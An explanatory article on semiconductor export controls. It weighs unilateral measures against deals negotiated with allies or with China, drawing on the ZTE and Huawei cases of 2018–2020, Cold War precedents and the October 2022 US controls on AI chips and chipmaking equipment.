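# When and how to impose semiconductor export controls: negotiated packages or unilateral measures

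## How chip export controls are made and how their timing can be chosen

An export control is a rule that bars companies from sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. Since 2018 the United States has used such rules to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, the chips that run supercomputers and artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), American officials have aimed to slow China's progress in computing and AI, including for military use, and to keep the American lead.

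A government that learns a rival's laboratories are buying a new AI processor has three options. It can ban the sale on its own authority within days. It can first ask the other countries that make such goods to adopt the same rule, which may take years. Or it can offer to drop the rule in exchange for a concession from the rival. Acting at once leaves the rival little time to stockpile, but foreign competitors may fill the orders and the rival may retaliate by cutting off supplies of its own. An agreement with the other supplier countries would stop their companies from filling the orders, but it may never be reached, and the rival keeps buying during the talks. Between 2018 and December 2026, the United States tried all three approaches with China, and China developed the means to retaliate with similar controls.

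### Who can restrict what

Making an advanced chip involves a long chain of suppliers. Engineers design it with specialised software, factories make it through steps such as etching and photolithography, which prints the circuit pattern with light, and other plants package and test it. Some stages have very few suppliers. American, Dutch and Japanese companies supply most chipmaking equipment, so their three governments can together block most sales, but one acting alone usually cannot. The trade is large enough that losing it would hurt the sellers too. According to the Congressional Research Service, American equipment exports to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021 and had fallen to $4.2 billion by 2024, not counting sales through third countries.

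Finished chips are harder to control than the machines that make them, as James Lewis, a former US export control negotiator, points out in *The End of Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Factories make chips by the billion, and older ones can often stand in for the newest. Lewis thinks joint action with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment set China back years, while bans on chips mostly spurred it to build its own. Other specialists reject his view of the chip bans.

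China dominates a different part of the supply chain, the mining and processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. It also supplies other minerals that chip factories and arms makers need. Its controls can cut exports quickly. After China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, its shipments of controlled products there fell 43 percent in the first two months and its rare earth shipments fell 78 percent, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*.

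### The American instruments, from fastest to slowest

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal authority for the American controls. It gives the president broad power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and unlike earlier export control statutes it has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how Congress let the previous law lapse, so presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the 24 years before 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

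BIS can move fastest with an is-informed letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a given item or customer. BIS publishes no rule, and the item may have been uncontrolled the day before. For notices under four sections of the regulations, BIS's *Control Policy* (2023) requires exporters to stop even goods already in transit. BIS sometimes sends letters before a formal rule, as it did with chip companies in 2022. But the letters can be unfair, since each binds only the company that receives it and competitors may go on selling. A lawyer in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained of this unequal treatment and added that the items appear on no public control list.

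The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which companies may not send controlled items without a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury joining where appropriate, decides who goes on it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, although an agency that loses can appeal through two higher bodies to the president. An American negotiator who offers to take a company off the list therefore needs either every agency's vote or a successful appeal. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese additions a year in 2014–2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

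One weakness of listing companies by name is that they can reorganise. In November 2020 the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, already on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

To control a type of product regardless of who buys it, BIS needs a regulation. It usually chooses an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comment period ends. Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, told companies in a briefing that BIS put its first broad chip controls on public display on 7 October 2022 and published them on 13 October, when a 60-day comment period began. The following year's equipment rule took effect on 17 November 2023, a month before comments closed. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) also contains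 the agency's reply to companies' comments on the 2022 equipment controls, which had by then applied for a year. The public part of the process is therefore short, but the drafting before it, which several departments must clear, can take much longer.

The foreign direct product rule extends the reach of US controls more than it speeds them up. It covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened it in May 2020 to stop foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei. A 2024 interim final rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, widened it again for equipment and advanced chips. The United States can also use the rule to press allies. It claimed authority over lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. Few allies could do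 the same in return. A CSIS (2025) study of allied export control laws found that most have no equivalent of this rule or of the Entity List.

An act of Congress takes the longest and is the hardest to undo. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of bills on chips and AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that by mid-July lawmakers were moving three China measures into the annual defence bill over Beijing's objections. The bill's text came out on 8 December, but the House had not yet voted on it. It would give Congress new power over advanced chip exports, require companies to track their chips, and include the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more equipment sales to China. The equipment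 proposal described in April by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026), gave allies 150 days to show progress before the Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule on its own. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the December version is softer.

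### China's counterparts

China used export restrictions to apply political pressure before it had a modern law for them. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan, it used ad hoc measures to curb rare earth shipments there, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*. The Export Control Law of 2020 gave such restrictions a formal legal basis. Its drafters borrowed heavily from the American system, including the use of lists of controlled items and restricted foreign organisations. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers the law.

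In the same year MOFCOM set up the unreliable entity list, a register of foreign companies whose trade with and investment in China the ministry can restrict. It resembles the American Entity List but works mainly as a penalty for firms that have offended the Chinese government, which risk losing the Chinese market. On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM added 14 names to the list, by Just Security's count.

Mineral licensing has turned out to be the stronger tool. From 2023 China gradually introduced export licence requirements for materials including gallium, germanium, graphite, tungsten and tellurium. A licence requirement is less strict than a ban, and MOFCOM can speed up or slow down approvals without publishing anything further. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by adding several rare earths to its control list. Exports to every country slowed at once because the requirement was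 not limited to American buyers, which hurt European and Asian manufacturers that had no part in the dispute.

### Controls by agreement: CoCom and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, allies usually kept technology from a rival by drawing up a shared list of restricted products. In 1949 the United States and its European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Japan also joined. It met in secret to decide which products its members would withhold from the Soviet bloc, and every decision had to be unanimous. Agreement was easy at first because Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war and depended on American money (Bown 2023). Congress added pressure in 1951 by denying aid to any country that did not apply the embargo. But CoCom had no treaty behind it, and of its 17 members only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning the resale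 of its goods from one foreign country to another, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. As the allies recovered, their interests diverged. By the late 1960s American firms were complaining that they were losing business to European and Japanese competitors because Washington's own controls were stricter than CoCom's.

The members of CoCom dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is a looser body with dozens of members, including Russia, and it targets no particular country. Members decide by consensus at a plenary that normally meets once a year, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, so any member can veto a change to the common list, though not another member's sales. A new or revised control takes three years on average, CSIS reports. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has had both a motive and the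 means to block proposals.

One American attempt follows that pattern closely. In January 2020 BIS put a temporary unilateral control on software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images, while American diplomats sought a matching control at Wassenaar. BIS renewed the control in 2021 and 2022, but Wassenaar's members never reached consensus, and it lapsed in January 2023. Still, the procedure can work. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* lists 46 controls on emerging technologies that the United States adopted with international partners from 2019 on, 15 of them through Wassenaar. One from August 2022 covers software for designing chips with an advanced type of transistor. The list has no later Wassenaar controls.

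Wassenaar and the other existing regimes grew out of efforts to stop the spread of weapons. Wolf and Weinstein argue in *COCOM's daughter?* that strategic controls against particular countries need a new allied regime. Smaller coalitions without Russia are one version of that idea.

### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to persuade West European governments to give up a pipeline that would bring them Soviet gas. Reagan argued in person to the West German chancellor and the French president that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but he failed to persuade them. After Poland's communist government declared martial law that December, the administration restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American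 companies and to foreign firms that produced under American licences. Like the later foreign direct product rule, this extension applied American law to factories in allied countries.

France refused to comply, and on 22 July its government ordered a French company to deliver the equipment, declaring that it "cannot accept the unilateral measures", according to Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*. The Commerce Department barred all American exports to a French firm. About a week later, Reagan softened the penalties to avoid a serious breach, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*.

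Meanwhile, the two sides were discussing a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union. A text was ready by 9 November, but National Security Council minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show that final allied approval depended on changes to the American sanctions. That day Reagan (1982), in *Diary Entry*, judged the agreement "more effective than our pipe line sanctions" and decided to lift the sanctions. On 13 November he announced "substantial agreement" among the industrial democracies (Reagan Library, 1982). The extended ban had lasted just under five months. French officials promptly denied that France was party to "what is perhaps not even an agreement", according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

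The June measure did badly at denying equipment to the Soviet Union. It is harder to say whether it worked as pressure on the allies. It gave Washington something to trade for a common policy, and the minutes suggest that such a trade took place. But a year of meetings had already begun to define what worried the Americans, and the French denial raises doubts about how much the allies had promised. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons, treats extraterritorial controls on allies as a source of political crises, and notes that even CoCom, in far more favourable conditions, suffered from mistrust and violations.

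### Four choices and two arguments

A government that has decided to restrict chips can time and package the measure in four ways:

1. **Unilateral and immediate.** It imposes the control as soon as it is ready, without first agreeing it with allies or with the target. Letters and interim final rules suit this.
2. **Unilateral on a regular schedule.** It still acts alone, but revises its controls at predictable intervals, so that an update looks like maintenance and less like a new attack. BIS revised its October 2022 rules in October 2023 and December 2024, which comes fairly close.
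3. **Agreed with allies.** The countries that supply the goods adopt matching controls, through a body such as CoCom or in a private deal.
4. **Agreed with the target.** The control, its suspension or its removal becomes one term of a bargain with the country it restricts.

Both kinds of agreement involve bundling, or making a control part of a negotiated package, but a group can support one kind without supporting the other. CSIS, for instance, wants more controls with allies but objects to using controls as bargaining chips with China. Unilateral and negotiated approaches can also be combined. In 1982 a unilateral measure became a term in a deal with allies, and the 150-day clause in the equipment bill would have put talks with allies under a unilateral deadline.

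Opponents of unilateral measures argue that acting alone provokes retaliation that does more harm than the control does good. China can now respond to chip controls by restricting mineral exports, harming carmakers and arms manufacturers that never sold a chip. A cutoff also gives the target a reason to replace the supplier for good. When Washington briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, CSIS writes, Beijing shifted money to local software firms and kept treating the effort as urgent after the restriction ended. Foreign competitors meanwhile take the lost orders. As an example, Lewis says strict American controls drove most machine-tool makers of the 1980s out of business. Wolf told the Senate in February 2023, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, that controls shared by allies are more effective and less counterproductive. On this view, a government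 should bring in the other suppliers first and talk with the rival about limits on both sides' controls before the next round begins.

Defenders of unilateral action answer that negotiation is too slow and lets controls be traded away. While governments talk, the rival can stockpile in anticipation of a restriction, and one reluctant partner can hold up all the others. That reluctance is often political. CSIS found that allies generally have the legal power to control some advanced chips and equipment, so a lack of legal power alone cannot explain why they have not matched American rules. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China, so it has much to lose by delaying them or giving them up. Bargaining with China also risks weakening later controls.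 Washington traditionally refused to trade security controls for commercial concessions, and Just Security warns that once it agrees to do so, Chinese negotiators will press for more and allies will hesitate to adopt restrictions that the United States may later trade away. A government persuaded by these arguments imposes the control when the security case is ready and keeps it out of trade talks.

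## ZTE and Huawei, 2018–2020: penalties eased during trade talks

President Donald Trump eased export restrictions on two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, during trade talks with Beijing. American officials had distrusted both companies for years, and in 2012 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee wrote a highly critical report about them, according to the political science site Good Authority.

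### The order that stopped ZTE

ZTE sells network equipment and cheap smartphones. In March 2017 it settled charges that it had illegally shipped American telecommunications equipment to Iran and North Korea and had misled investigators. It accepted $1.19 billion in penalties and promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The settlement also included a seven-year denial order, which would have barred ZTE from any transaction subject to American export rules, but BIS suspended the order on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

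BIS activated the denial order against ZTE on 15 April 2018 because the company had made false statements to BIS about disciplining employees who had broken the law, and had paid those employees full bonuses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) calls this a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

American firms supplied only an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to the legal news site JD Supra, but these included Qualcomm's smartphone chips. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE said it had ceased its major operating activities (Bloomberg, *China's ZTE ceases major operations after U.S. trade ban*, 2018). The company had 80,000 employees. *China's ZTE teeters as US ban hits operations* (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018) quotes one buyer of its parts as saying that it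 had stopped making everything that contained a chip.

### Trump's intervention

By then the order had become a subject of the trade talks. Chinese officials objected to it when an American delegation visited Beijing in early May, and Xi Jinping raised it with Trump by telephone on the evening of 8 May. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, later wrote in a memoir that Trump said on the call he had told Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross "to work something out for China", and Xi answered that he would then owe Trump a favour (Zheng, *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’*).

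Five days later Trump (2018), in *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost", he explained. The next day he added that ZTE bought many American parts and that his decision reflected "the larger trade deal". Trump (2018), in *Tweets of May 16, 2018*, wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's statement a month earlier.

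ZTE and BIS signed a new settlement on 7 June. The company paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, on top of the $892 million it had already paid under the 2017 agreement. It replaced its whole board and senior leadership, and for ten years it had to employ a compliance team chosen by BIS and answerable to it. BIS also imposed a new denial order, suspended for the same ten years. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) calls these the harshest terms ever imposed in such a case. "We still retain the power to shut them down again", Ross said in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after activating it. That day, the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) noted that members of Congress from both parties were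 still backing legislation to restore the ban, but it was not restored.

### What the rescue of ZTE bought

The United States got a good deal from ZTE. What it got from China is much less clear.

One candidate is Qualcomm's proposed purchase of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, which every regulator except China's had approved. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Chinese officials had held up the application in response to the ZTE order, then offered to restart their review after Trump changed his mind. By 28 May they were reportedly about to approve it (Meyer, 2018, *The World’s Biggest Ever Semiconductor Merger May Be Back on Track*). But they never did, and Qualcomm gave up when the deadline passed in late July, less than two weeks after BIS lifted the ban. In December Xi told Trump he was "open to approving" the purchase, but Qualcomm replied that it was too late (Fortune, 2018).

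If ZTE's rescue was conditional on China approving Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, China did not meet that condition. The rescue may not have depended on the purchase, however. Caixin Global's *Qualcomm’s NXP Purchase Scrapped After Deadline Passes* (2018) says Beijing had its own concerns about the combination, and that it approved two other chip purchases involving American companies while Qualcomm waited.

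Farm trade is another possibility. WBUR's *Chinese Firm ZTE And Trump's Trade Deals* (2018) cites a Wall Street Journal report from May that the two governments were discussing ZTE together with China's agricultural tariffs. Some analysts also suspected that Trump wanted Xi's help before his June summit with North Korea's leader. Good Authority offers the most modest explanation, that Trump made concessions to keep China negotiating and to get concessions in return. The talks continued, but so did the trade war, and by December the two sides needed a 90-day truce to stop it from escalating.

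### Huawei's listing and the Osaka promise

Huawei was a bigger target and faced a different kind of restriction. On 16 May 2019 BIS put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates, in 26 countries and territories, on the Entity List. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a criminal indictment of Huawei in New York and warns that the company would otherwise use its affiliates to evade the restrictions. Suppliers could still apply for licences, unlike under a denial order, but BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) explained.

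Four days later BIS eased the restrictions with a 90-day temporary general licence, which allowed some dealings with Huawei to continue without individual applications. The licence gave customers time to find other suppliers and Commerce time to decide what to do about telephone companies that depended on Huawei equipment. BIS renewed it several times and let it expire in August 2020.

A week after the listing, Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" and, in the same remarks, said he could imagine including it in a trade deal (BBC, *Trump says Huawei could be part of trade deal*). Two days before Trump and Xi met at the G20 summit in Osaka, MOFCOM's spokesman urged Washington to cancel its sanctions on Huawei immediately (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

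After the meeting on 29 June, Trump said American companies could again sell to Huawei, provided the equipment raised no great security problem. In *Tweets of June 29, 2019*, Trump (2019) wrote that he had agreed to this at the request of both Xi and American technology companies. In the same message he said that he would not raise tariffs during the talks and that China would start buying large amounts of American farm goods. Caixin Global (2019) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry envoy welcomed the Huawei promise "if the U.S. can commit to its words".

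The promise turned out to be limited. About two weeks later, Ross told exporters that Commerce would license sales that did not threaten national security (*Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*). But Huawei stayed on the list, the same items still needed licences, and BIS still presumed it would deny them. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, neither Commerce nor BIS explained at the time which sales would qualify. In August, BIS listed 46 more Huawei affiliates.

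The vague promises each side made at Osaka lasted about a month. On 1 August, 33 days after the meeting, Trump complained that China had agreed to buy large quantities of American farm products "but did not do so", and announced a 10 percent tariff on another $300 billion of Chinese goods (Trump 2019, *Tweets of August 1, 2019*). Beijing called the accusation groundless (Gu and Daly 2019, *China dismisses Trump agri purchase claim, says honoring pledges*). It then told state companies to stop buying American farm products, according to a Financial Times report in Farm Policy News' *Trade War Escalates* (2019). The same report puts China's soybean orders since the previous September at 14 million tonnes, against 25 to 30 million in a normal year before the trade war. Most of that period came before Osaka, so the figures do not settle who was right.

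### The January 2020 trade agreement and the rule that followed it

Lo reported in the South China Morning Post that Trump had said at Osaka he would save the larger Huawei question for the end of the trade negotiations. The two governments reached their "phase one" agreement in December 2019 and signed it in January 2020. It has chapters on intellectual property, technology transfer, farm goods, financial services, currency and Chinese purchases, but none on export controls. Huawei remained on the Entity List.

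According to Fortune (2020), Bolton writes in his book that Trump went further, offering to reverse the criminal prosecution of Huawei if that would help secure the trade agreement. Bolton was by then a fierce critic of the president, and the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, called a different claim in the book "absolutely untrue". The prosecution was still under way when Trump signed the agreement.

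Four months after the signing, the United States sharply tightened its restrictions on Huawei. The 2019 listing had left a large gap, because Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid factories in Taiwan to make them, and American rules did not cover most chips made in foreign factories. On 15 May 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to close the gap. A foreign factory that used certain American equipment or software now needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Leading chip factories everywhere relied on American equipment, so the rule reached almost all of them.

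BIS gave the factories 120 days to finish and ship orders already in production, which also gave Huawei time to build up stock. The May rule did not cover standard chips designed by other companies, so BIS extended it to those in August. The justification had also changed. Just Security notes that the original complaint was about the diversion of American technology to Iran, while the later one was about the danger that Chinese intelligence services could put back doors in telephone networks around the world.

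The United States did not ask China for anything in exchange for withholding the 2020 rule. It issued the rule despite the trade agreement, which remained in force afterward.

### China's response

These two cases offer little support for the argument that unilateral measures provoke heavy retaliation. China came closest when it delayed Qualcomm's merger, but its motive is uncertain. It halted purchases of US farm goods in August 2019 in response to new tariffs. China did not cut off minerals over ZTE or Huawei, although it did so in later disputes. Two likely reasons are that it still lacked a modern legal basis and that Xi had reason to think a direct appeal to Trump would work, since it had worked for ZTE.

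China's slower response, replacing American technology with its own, mattered more. Zhang and Mcmorrow report that in April 2018, the month of the ZTE order, Xi told scientists that "China must rely on itself for core technologies", and officials confirmed that they were raising a very large new fund for chips. China had long wanted to replace American technology, but CSIS argues that the growing use of controls and other restrictions won over Chinese organisations that had not been fully committed to the effort. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The Export Control Law of 2020 also gave Beijing the means to respond with controls of its own.

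### Were export controls never bargaining chips?

CSIS wrote in 2026 that historically export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" and that governments adjusted them only when the adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. It says the shift towards using them that way began under the Biden administration, and its account does not mention ZTE or Osaka.

A defender of the claim could answer that ZTE's denial order was a punishment for past conduct, not an export control in the relevant sense. A control on chips exists because of what the buyer might do with them, so a government that drops one in return for soybean orders accepts that danger for money. Law enforcement agencies, by contrast, routinely settle cases over past conduct for fines and promises of better behavior, and ZTE paid more and accepted closer supervision than it had in 2017. On this view, the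 June settlement was a plea bargain and did not break the rule against trading security controls.

Although the order against ZTE was a legal penalty, Trump still made it part of the trade negotiations. ZTE's lawyers negotiated the terms, but the decision to negotiate came out of a conversation between two presidents, one of whom said publicly that it was part of a trade deal. Good Authority notes that the United States rarely negotiates away legal penalties for political and economic concessions. It quotes a former Obama administration official who feared that other countries would now impose tariffs so they could trade them for leniency in law enforcement cases.

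The defence fits Huawei less well. Huawei's listing cited alleged crimes, but no court had convicted the company, and BIS justified the later additions by a "significant risk" of future harm to American security or foreign policy, which is the reasoning behind an ordinary security control. Trump promised to relax the restrictions in the same message in which he announced farm purchases. The only good defence of that promise is that he delivered little of it. Reagan provides an older counterexample. In 1982 he gave up his pipeline sanctions for a common policy with allies, not because the Soviet Union had changed its conduct.

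So "never" is wrong, and Just Security's wording, that Washington traditionally refused to make such trades, is more accurate because a tradition can have exceptions. There is also little evidence that American officials imposed either restriction to trade it away later. Each had a legal or security justification before the president brought it into the talks. Even in 2018, however, Chinese officials regarded the ZTE order as part of Trump's trade demands, Zhang and Mcmorrow reported, and a Chinese professor of international relations told them that the order's message was to compromise on trade.

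## October 2022: the United States acts first and signs its allies later

The restrictions on ZTE and Huawei applied to named companies. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, to all of China. The other main suppliers of that equipment, the Netherlands and Japan, had not yet agreed to restrict it. Their rules took effect between July 2023 and January 2024, and Chinese chipmakers kept buying the equipment in the meantime.

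### What the rule restricted

The first target was the graphics processing unit, or GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs the leading GPUs, but factories abroad make them, so BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule, as it had against Huawei. That brought every advanced GPU in the world under American control, as Rasser and Wolf explain in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022). BIS would deny licence applications by default.

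The equipment controls required exporters to get a licence to send any machine on a short list of advanced equipment anywhere in China. Exporters also needed a licence for ordinary American equipment if they knew it would go to a factory making advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, BIS set the threshold at 16 or 14 nanometres. These figures name manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. BIS set separate limits for two types of memory chip. Licences for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

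The rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they were only servicing a foreign machine. ASML and Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, soon took staff covered by the rule off this work.

The equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on services five days later and the chip controls after two weeks. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a few generations behind and had relaxed the limits as technology advanced. The Biden administration meant to keep the limits fixed so that China would fall further behind each year, according to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*.

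### Why Washington did not wait

American officials had been discussing equipment restrictions with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office in January 2021. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, while those talks were still moving slowly. Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

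After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August, China held large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly, though the controls were not a response to them. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed licences to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

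The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the same urgency when it skipped public comment before issuing the October rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the chip control as "unilateral" and promises to replace it if a multilateral regime adopts one. Adoption was unlikely because Russia could block decisions at Wassenaar.

The Dutch had reasons to hesitate. They were willing to stop sales to the Chinese military, but most of the chips in question went into commercial products, and the threat looked indirect. The Dutch equipment maker ASM International expected the American rules alone to cut its sales in China by 40 percent. Japan was more sympathetic but had little reason to act without the Netherlands.

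Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, explained the decision three weeks after the rule came out, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said the allies kept asking whether the United States had "skin in the game", and he called the rule a "down payment". Only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list, and he expected a deal before ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron could develop their own versions.

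### The case for acting in 2022

Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf defended the timing in December 2022, when there was still no allied deal. Rasser, a former CIA officer, was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Wolf was a former assistant secretary of commerce. The A100 had been the best chip available until Nvidia released the much better H100 that October. Their first argument was that any further delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on such chips, because no other government controlled them.

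They then consider the objection that Washington was using its leverage too early. The computing power needed for the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, a model in 2025 would need roughly 12 times as much as one in 2022, so a cutoff then would hurt China more than one in 2022.

Rasser and Wolf doubt that anyone could count on this. It is hard to forecast the technology of a country that hides its progress, especially far ahead. Because computing is expensive, researchers also have a strong reason to find methods that need less of it. And Chinese developers could rent computing power from data centres abroad, which neither American nor allied controls generally prohibited. Waiting might therefore have left Washington with less leverage. But the option to rent also counts against the 2022 ban, since Chinese companies could use it immediately.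 By spring 2023 some were doing so, according to CSIS.

The administration first restricted sales by Applied Materials and Lam Research, two large American equipment makers, to show its Dutch allies that the United States would bear some of the cost.

Rasser and Wolf concede that the controls would make Beijing keener to replace American technology, but argue that China "cannot will its way to autarky". It had missed its 2015 targets for domestic chips, and it lacked skills and components that money alone could not supply. CSIS argues instead that China had been trying as hard as it could since the ZTE order. An American official told its researchers, "On a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". If so, the rule could provoke little additional effort. Rasser and Wolf are more concerned that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products to escape the rules, which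 they call a calculated risk that diplomacy would have to manage.

Their argument works better for chips than for equipment, because the United States could cut off only the GPUs by itself. Rasser and Wolf themselves warned that Tokyo Electron and ASM International could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, a more pessimistic estimate than Estevez's.

### How long the allies took

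Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said a deal might take up to nine months, but the governments reached one in less than four. In January 2023 Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, hosted his counterparts from both countries in Washington. By the end of the month Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to adopt controls.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan published no text of what they had agreed. The Diplomat (2023) reported that a White House spokesman would not say whether there was a deal, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Each ally would write its own rules rather than simply adopt the American ones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

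Drafting the Japanese and Dutch rules took longer than the final round of talks. Japan presented its plan on 31 March (CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*), issued the rules in May and put them into force in late July, more than nine months after the American rule. The Dutch government announced its rules in June and put them into force on 1 September, almost 11 months after the American rule. Companies that already had Dutch licences could keep delivering the equipment they covered until 1 January 2024, nearly 15 months after the American rule.

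The sequence of events suggests that acting first helped bring the allies in. Some 20 months of talks had produced no agreement before October 2022, and officials told The Wire China that discussions sped up afterwards. But American pressure may have mattered more than American sacrifice. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, summarised the Japanese government's view for The Wire China: "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

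The allies also agreed to less than Washington wanted. Rasser and Wolf had predicted that getting them to restrict their own engineers, as the United States had restricted Americans, would be "a bridge too far." The three governments did disagree over whether Dutch and Japanese nationals could service machines in China, and the American rules remained the strictest.

### What Chinese companies bought in between

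Until the allied rules took effect, Chinese chipmakers could buy Dutch and Japanese machines that the United States wanted to keep from them. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites these figures from a Financial Times analysis of customs data.

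The increase does not measure how much restricted technology reached China, because China was also building many factories for older chips, which it could equip legally from any country. The figures also leave out spare parts and components, and people in the industry told CSIS that South Korean companies were selling plenty of both. They also said South Koreans were training Chinese staff to maintain American machines.

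The memory chipmaker YMTC shows how much foreign suppliers could matter. In December 2022 the United States put it on the Entity List, with a presumption that license applications to sell it anything American would be denied. YMTC had to abandon its most advanced product, at least for a time. By autumn 2023 it was reportedly preparing to restart advanced production with subsidies, the American machines it already owned, Dutch and Japanese equipment, and improving Chinese tools. It had been preparing for American controls since 2019.

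CSIS concludes that only countrywide controls, imposed by all three governments at once and without warning, would have had a clear path to shutting down China's most advanced logic factories. That is a serious criticism of going first, because the October rule gave Chinese buyers months of notice that Dutch and Japanese restrictions might follow. But the alternative would have required the three governments to agree in secret on something they had failed to agree on since early 2021. Chinese companies were also buying equipment from American and other suppliers throughout those talks, so waiting longer for agreement would have given them time to buy more.

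### The chip in Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took it apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by China's leading chipmaker, SMIC. That was well beyond the 14-nanometre line. The administration had hoped to push Chinese factories back behind that line by depriving them of parts and maintenance, but it had failed to do so at SMIC.

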